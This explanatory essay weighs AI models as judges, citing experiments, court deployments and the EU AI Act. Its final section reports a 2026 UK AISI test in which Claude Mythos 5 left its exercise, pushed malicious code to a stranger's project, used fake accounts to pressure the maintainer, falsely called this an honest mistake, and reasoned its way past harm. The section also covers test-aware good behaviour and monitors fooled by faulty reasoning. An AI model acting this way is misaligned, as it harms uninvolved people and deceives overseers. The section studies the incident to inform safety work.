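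Posner and Saran favour the opposite reading. In *Judge AI*, they call the apparent weakness of human judges a strength, because judges can depart from rules that would produce bad outcomes. Norton and Rapoport, a bankruptcy judge and a law professor, quote the passage. For example, a prosecutor might charge a 15-year-old with distributing child pornography because she sent her boyfriend a nude photograph of herself. The words of the statute may cover what she did, but lawmakers passed it to protect children like her. A judge who looks for a way to dismiss the charge seems to understand the law better than one who convicts her.

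Posner and Saran also compare GPT-4o with law students. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making* (2024) reports that 91 students at elite law schools followed precedent and disregarded sympathy when deciding the war crimes appeal. GPT-4o later did much the same. Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o is a worse judge than the professionals, unless students are better judges than professionals.

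The judges' experience doesn't by itself show that they were right to disregard precedent. Experienced judges are surely better than students at many things, such as running a trial and noticing when a witness is evasive, but they may not be better at everything. A surgeon with thirty years' experience may wash her hands less carefully than a student who has just learned why it matters. To know whether the judges disregarded precedent out of wisdom or habit, we would need other evidence that their decisions were better.

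The experiments can't provide that evidence. They record whether a decision followed the law, and Posner and Saran, like Klerman and Spamann, call any departure from it an error, though they acknowledge that a judge who departs from the usual reading of a standard may be using discretion that the standard allows. Suppose a judge clears Horvat despite a precedent against him. Someone who thinks judges should only apply the law will call the decision a mistake, while someone who thinks they should also correct the law's results may call it just. Testing more judges or more cases would give a more precise count of such departures, but both people could still interpret them as they did before.

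The human judges' departures from the law are nevertheless poor examples of wise discretion. Courts commonly consider remorse when they choose a sentence, but the judges in Horvat's case were deciding guilt. In the car accident case, the judges departed from the law without favouring the sympathetic party, which looks more like confusion than mercy. This argument also relies on a view of what should influence a judge, but most defenders of discretion would share that view.

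Norton's description of her own work doesn't fit either reading neatly. When the law compels a bad result, she says, she will "hold my nose and do it". But she may rule from the bench instead of writing an opinion, explain in a footnote that she dislikes the result, or urge the higher court to reconsider its approach. She also warns the lawyers beforehand that they might do better to settle. An experiment that records only the verdict would not capture any of this.

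### Choosing between law and justice

A better test would check whether decisions differ between cases in which following the rule seems just and cases in which it doesn't. Katz and Zamir come closer to this in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The people balanced the legal rule against justice in the particular case, whereas the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to do justice.

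This casts doubt on the claim that GPT-4o's formalism is "deeply embedded in its architecture", because a model that abandons the rules when told to do justice isn't a formalist by nature. The claim comes from a summary of *Judge AI* that Claude wrote and Posner and Saran lightly edited. Katz and Zamir also found that models became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy or to predict what judges would do, though the same kinds of prompt had failed with the war crimes appeal.

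A model that becomes very strict or very lenient when told to may be more worrying than one that is always strict, because whoever writes the instructions would settle the hardest part of the teenager's case before the model had read it. A justice ministry could use one line in a system prompt to decide whether thousands of defendants faced a strict judge or a lenient one, and the defendants might never see that line. These models are no longer the latest, and newer ones may balance strictness and leniency better.

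The choice of model can matter just as much. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes 158,388 pieces of advice from five AI systems on whether to break a contract when a more profitable offer comes along. Suppose a carpenter has promised to build Anna's kitchen, and a hotel then offers him enough for the same weeks that he could cover all of Anna's losses and still make more money. Some legal scholars think he should break his promise, because then nobody is worse off. Others think a promise is worth more than the money. Before the researchers varied the instructions, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time.

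Each model was very consistent on its own. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, the sentences that GPT, Gemini and Claude gave in two fictional cases of rape and violence also varied less than those of 123 retired judges. Such consistency would keep a defendant's sentence from depending on which judge they get. But if every court used the same model, a mistaken view of punishment would affect them all, as with hospitals that all use one model. When judges disagree, it is at least clear that a question is open, and a higher court can then settle it.

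### What judges know

The objection to computer judges is older than language models. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum, the creator of ELIZA, discussed the AI pioneer John McCarthy's question of what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. McCarthy's answer was "nothing", so he saw no reason why AI researchers shouldn't try to build machines that make judicial decisions.

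Weizenbaum thought people learn much of what they know about each other by having a body, growing up in a family and living among others, and that they can't put all of it into words. A judge who has been humiliated understands what a landlord did to a tenant by reading out her debts in front of her children. A computer has no such history, so Weizenbaum doubted it could face human problems in human terms.

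Language models have weakened this part of the argument, because they have learned a great deal about humiliation from people who wrote about it, without developers having to spell it out as rules. But Weizenbaum's main objection was that although a computer might reach correct verdicts, it would do so on a basis that no human being should accept. He concluded that we ought not to give computers the task however well they perform, so GPT-5's perfect score doesn't answer his objection.

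The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith later drew a related distinction between calculation, which he calls reckoning, and judgement in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). A system that calculates works on representations of the world, and may do so far better than people. Judgement also requires a commitment to the world itself. Someone who judges cares whether the representations are true and takes responsibility for acting on them.

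Suppose a program works out a sentence for a 20-year-old defendant using a court file that lists a burglary in 1990. The program may calculate correctly from the file. A judge should notice that the defendant hadn't been born when the burglary took place and stop the hearing, because her duty is to him rather than to his file.

A language model could well notice the dates too, so defenders of AI judges can ask what Smith's commitment adds. If it helps a judge catch such errors, researchers can test whether a model catches them equally well. If it never changes a decision, it is unclear why the defendant should insist on a judge who has it. Smith could reply that nobody can test for every error in advance, and that a person who cares about getting it right will keep looking for the ones nobody thought of. That is plausible for the best judges, but some judges don't look very hard.

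Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, applies the objection to a system that accurately predicts how a good human judge would decide. He thinks an AI judge is undesirable in principle because its predictions would still come from correlations between such things as patterns of syntax in legal texts. The Othello network is a reason for caution about this description, because it learned to predict moves by keeping track of a board. A network trained on legal texts might also learn to represent debts, promises and injuries. Researchers would have to examine the network's internal workings to establish whether it uses those representations when it decides a case.

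The most common reply to all these objections is that human judges are worse than the objections assume. People often cite a study of Israeli parole hearings in which prisoners' chances fell as more time passed since the judges had eaten. That is weak evidence, because nobody assigned the cases to times of day at random, and critics have argued that the order of the cases explains much of the pattern. The war crimes experiment is better evidence, because the judges were deliberately given different versions of the case. If some of them cleared Horvat because he seemed a decent man, they too decided for a reason they were unwilling to put in writing.

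Another drawback of insisting on human judges is delay. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports that Pakistan had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024 and fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. A farmer who waits ten years for a ruling on who owns his field doesn't benefit from a human judge's wisdom during those years. But a country can increase its courts' capacity by hiring more judges or giving existing ones better tools, so the backlog doesn't by itself show that a machine should decide who owns the field.

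### Accuracy and the right to decide

Even a machine that was right more often than any judge might not be entitled to decide cases. A neighbour who correctly works out who stole your bicycle is still not allowed to lock the thief in his cellar. A court may imprison the thief because it has legal authority, hears his side, gives reasons and can be overruled. Philosophers call this entitlement legitimacy and distinguish it from accuracy.

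The reasons a court gives should be the ones that produced its decision. Otherwise the losing party can't tell what to refute, and a higher court may correct an argument that didn't affect the outcome. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones* reports that, in an April 2026 lecture, Posner named this requirement as an obstacle to AI judges because it isn't clear that the reasons a model gives "are the motivations for their actual decisions". Claude's mistaken account of how it added two numbers is a small example of this.

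Judges' silence about Horvat's character suggests that they have this problem too. Posner's term for the gap between how judges make decisions and how they justify them is the paradox of the official story. Models learn from published opinions, which contain only the official story. A model might therefore follow judges' stated reasons more faithfully than judges themselves do. Whether that is a defect depends again on whether the unstated reasons are wisdom or prejudice.

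Models have one clear advantage over human judges, which is that a court can test them repeatedly on the same case without their remembering earlier attempts. Before using a model, a court could have it decide the same appeal a thousand times with the defendant's nationality changed, and publish the results. This wouldn't reveal the model's reasons in a particular case, but it could rule out some bad ones.

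It is harder to make a model accountable. A human judge signs the decision, can be disciplined for misconduct, and has to live with having sent someone to prison. US federal judges also hold office for life and can't have their pay cut, which protects them from the government when it is a party to the case. A model has no comparable independence. If the government runs the model, it may be a party to cases that its own model decides. If a company runs the model, the company can change or withdraw it, and may also end up in court.

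Appeals work because someone else reviews the case. A second hearing before the same model would add little, since the model would repeat any mistake it makes consistently. A different model might reach the opposite result, as the study of broken contracts suggests, but someone would then have to decide which result to accept. Posner told his audience that for close calls he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

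Legitimacy is easier to establish in private arbitration, where the parties can agree in advance on who decides. Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT* describes an AI arbitrator from the American Arbitration Association, which provides arbitrators for disputes outside court. Two firms that want a cheap and quick answer have good reason to use one. The case for using one is weaker when a customer agreed to it only through a clause she never read in her phone contract.

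### Courts that already use AI

Surveys suggest that most US federal judges use AI tools in some way, according to the report on Posner's lecture. The best-known example is Judge Kevin Newsom, who considered in 2024 whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Dictionaries didn't settle the question, so Newsom asked ChatGPT what the word ordinarily means. Its answer didn't decide the case. Newsom said at the Harvard event that judges shouldn't ask ChatGPT to answer the question before the court.

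A court in Washington, D.C., overturned a woman's conviction for cruelty to her dog, which she had left in a parked car for over an hour when it was 98°F (37°C) outside. A judge in the case used ChatGPT in discussing whether the danger was common knowledge, according to Reason's *D.C. Judge Uses ChatGPT in Discussing Whether "Common Knowledge" Inference in Criminal* (2025). Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that language models aren't yet fit for such work in judges' chambers, even just to interpret a word.

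Other countries have gone further. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes a Chinese system that finds similar cases and drafts judgments, along with regional projects that offer "robojudges". Brazil has the world's highest rate of litigation, and its courts are building their own generative AI. Rules adopted there in 2025 forbid some uses, such as predicting from someone's personality whether they will reoffend, and require safeguards for others. Ferrari, a Brazilian judge, served on the working group for regulating generative AI in the country's courts, so she knows the system well but isn't a neutral observer.

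The strongest evidence on what an AI assistant does for a court comes from Pakistan, where Mehmood and colleagues randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The first group received JudgeGPT, which draws on Pakistani statutes and rulings, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT but only a general course on technology and law. The third took the general course without receiving JudgeGPT. Training in the tool increased its use fourfold compared with the general course.

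In a district where a typical share of judges had both the assistant and the training, courts resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, or 6.3% above the average. People appealed a slightly smaller share of decisions, which is reassuring, though people also accept wrong decisions when they can't afford to appeal. Judges mainly used JudgeGPT to clarify legal concepts and help with drafting, and the training steered them away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers take more work to check. The trial supports giving judges an assistant, but it didn't test letting the assistant decide cases.

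The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes a similar distinction. It classifies AI as high-risk if courts use it to research or interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case. The same goes for similar uses in arbitration and other ways of settling disputes out of court. Administrative tasks, such as removing names from published judgments, are not considered high-risk. High-risk systems must meet requirements that include record-keeping and human oversight. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date for these requirements, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

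The Act's preamble says that AI may support judges but that the final decision must remain human. How much this protects a litigant depends on how the judge works. A judge who reads the file first and then compares her view with the model's draft has made a decision. If she has sixty cases that day and signs each draft after a glance, the model has in effect decided them, and her signature makes this harder to see.

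## When a model's stated judgement and its conduct differ: the 2026 UK test incident

A judge can reject a model's draft before it affects anyone. Often no one checks a model's actions in this way when it works as an agent, carrying out a long task by itself with tools such as a web browser. An agent has to act on its good judgements as well as state them, and in July 2026 a leading model failed to do so.

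### What the model did

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tests how well new models can carry out cyberattacks. In its capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve hidden data. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 failed to do this by the permitted means and turned to the public internet, where it chose a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code to the project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

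XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that an outside developer noticed the malicious code and warned about it. Mythos 5 called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it and tried to put the code back. The maintainer never accepted the code, and the model stopped only when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

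UK AISI had run the exercise 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, a model acted against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", as Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports.

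UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access during the test and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It hadn't told the models to stay off the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In some versions of the exercise, the instructions mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. These conditions explain how the model could reach a stranger's project, but they don't excuse lying to the stranger.

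### Replaying the decision

Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as "personas", meaning characters invented for the exercise. If it had good reason to believe this, its mistake was about the facts rather than about right and wrong. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation by replaying the run from just before the model submitted the code:

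1. During a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from this point and replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones.
2. They added up to 16 clarifications. These included statements that the maintainer was not an authorised target and that an attack would affect real people.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program imitated the internet, so that nothing it did could reach anyone.
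4. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the exercise allowed it.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in 25 out of 25 runs, though the researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. If its true rate of continuing were below about 89%, it would continue in all 25 runs less than 5% of the time.

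A direct order had much more effect. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. The model was therefore able to refrain, but information about the harm hadn't been enough to make it do so.

The summary still listed the attack among the next steps, so the model may have treated the plan as settled. That may explain part of the result, but it is a poor defence. A demolition worker whose notes give the next address and mention that a family lives there ought to stop, even if the plan says to go ahead.

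Other models showed the same gap as Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The six included GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the problem isn't limited to Anthropic's models. But the size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, all made by Anthropic.

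### Did the model know better?

Perhaps the models didn't think about harm while they were working, and the question made them think about it. Their written reasoning gives this some support, since only 11 to 57% of the runs with an attack, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. This fits Kilov and colleagues' finding that models can reason well about morally relevant facts but often fail to notice them.

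That can't be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 sometimes considered the possibility of harm and argued it away. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad arguments for thinking that he or she was not:

- The maintainer's profile mentioned AI coding tools, so the maintainer was probably a planted character. Many human programmers use such tools.
- The exercise had to be solvable, so its designers must have provided this route. This assumes that the attack was part of the exercise, which was the point in dispute.
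- The dates were in 2026, so the environment was artificial. It really was 2026.

The researchers identified 15 types of bad argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model had been careless, some of its mistakes should have supported the conclusion that the maintainer was real. Lack of ability doesn't explain the mistakes either, since less capable Anthropic models made fewer of them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", because the model seemed to favour conclusions that would let it finish the task.

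Its answers also got worse during the attack. With all 16 clarifications in place, the researchers repeated their questions after every turn, and Mythos 5 said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. New evidence doesn't seem to explain the change. Another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen during the 25 runs, and found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of them and evidence for a link in only one.

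The researchers suspect that training rewarded models for completing tasks even when doing so required a false conclusion, but they couldn't confirm this without access to the training data. They also relied heavily on the model's written reasoning, which may not describe what really happened, as with Claude's account of how it does addition.

A model's answer to a direct question may not show what it will conclude when the right answer would keep it from finishing a task. It is therefore too simple to say that Mythos 5 knew the attack was wrong and did it anyway. People can behave similarly. A man who wants to drive home from a party may persuade himself that he has had only two glasses of wine when he has had five. If a friend had asked him the day before whether it is wrong to drive after five glasses, he would have said yes and meant it. But that opinion doesn't stop him from driving,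 because his wish to get home has distorted his view of the facts.

### Stated values and choices in other studies

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) also found that language models' choices often didn't match their stated values. It asked models how far they agreed with particular values in situations from twelve cultures, then had them choose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. The size of the mismatch varied considerably between models and situations. The replayed attack is a more demanding test because the model had a goal, tools and an obstacle in its way, whereas choosing an action from a list is still answering a question.

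People who know a lot about ethics don't reliably act on it either. For *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust asked several hundred American professors about their moral opinions and conduct, and checked some of the answers against records such as voting histories. About 60% of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, not far below the 45% of professors outside philosophy. The ethicists didn't clearly behave better than the other professors on any issue in the study.

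This is a good reply to anyone who expects a model to behave well because it scores well on moral questions, since that inference fails for people too. It is a weaker defence of Mythos 5, because many people disagree with the ethicists about meat, and a professor who orders a steak isn't deceiving anyone. A fairer comparison would be with professors who say that fraud harms real people and then commit it, and few professors do that.

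### Newer models, and models that suspect a test

To find out how common such attacks are, Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises and ran each exercise several times. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason stated in its written reasoning for not doing so. Mythos and Opus are Anthropic's models.

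| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
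| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have a perfect record, but only Opus 5.5 held back mainly because it judged the attack to be wrong. GPT-5.5 didn't attack because it couldn't find a way to. A more capable model with the same attitude might succeed, and the rates for OpenAI's models did rise from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and then to GPT-6 Astra. Astra's result is hard to interpret, however, because it stated in 89% of its runs that its results were fabricated, so it may have thought it wasn't attacking anyone.

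Anthropic's models improved after Mythos 5, but the newer ones also suspected much more often that someone was testing their conduct rather than their hacking skills. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, while UK AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved better because they recognised a test.

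A rough calculation shows how much suspicion would have to explain. Suppose a newer model is simply a more suspicious Mythos 5, which never attacks when it suspects such a test and attacks in 60% of all other runs. For its overall rate to be 1%, the share of runs in which it suspects a test, *s*, must satisfy

0.60 × (1 − *s*) = 0.01,

which makes *s* about 98%. Anthropic's own audits, which examine a model's internal activity and can therefore detect unspoken suspicion, give much lower figures. As cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports, awareness of being tested influenced a choice in 32% of the audited transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. This suggests that training deserves some of the credit. But the audits used different scenarios, and a hacking exercise may look more like a test than most of them did.

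The figure rose to 43% for the newer Mythos 5.2, and cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. If models behave well because they suspect a test, their test results will be a poor guide to how they behave when they think nobody is checking.

Real incidents seem to be rare so far. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four others, in which Claude models gained access to outside systems. The models had more excuse in those cases, because they had wrongly been told they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training, and found no further cases as serious.

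### Two developers' answers

Anthropic relies largely on the model's own judgement. Its constitution for Claude absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping anyone to make weapons capable of mass casualties, and gives very high priority to not undermining human oversight. Beyond that, Askell and colleagues mostly avoid rules, which they say fail in unforeseen situations. They also worry that a model trained to follow a rule where it does no good may learn a bad general lesson, for example that protecting itself from blame matters more than helping people.

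Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct of September 2026 ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model must accept being shut down, and it must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The Next Web reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave a reason for this approach in October. He argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, so an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task.

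Microsoft's approach lets people limit the damage a model does without first knowing whether its values are good. But a model that puts control first depends heavily on the people in control. Anthropic's approach offers more protection when those people give a terrible order or something happens that nobody planned for, but only if the model's judgement stays sound under pressure.

Mythos 5's conduct in the UK test went against all the advice that Anthropic's constitution already gave for such situations. The constitution warns Claude against motivated reasoning when something blocks a task, and asks it to be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal. It also says that even when Claude suspects a test, it is "prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real".

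The replays give some support to Microsoft's preference for firm rules, since a direct order stopped most of the attacks when 16 clarifications had not. But that order named the people the model must leave alone, and nobody can list every stranger in advance. A general rule against working around the limits of a task would cover the case, but the model would still have to recognise that the rule applies. One of the 16 clarifications said that the maintainer was not an authorised target, and Mythos 5 attacked anyway. Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training when the draft was published, so there is no evidence yet that a model trained on it would do better or worse.

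Developers can also restrict what a model is able to do, whatever its judgement. UK AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests. Monitoring is another safeguard, but it can fail if the monitor relies on the model's explanations. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the earlier incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. A monitor that checked the actions themselves, such as creating a fake account, would have a better chance because it would not depend on the model's explanation.
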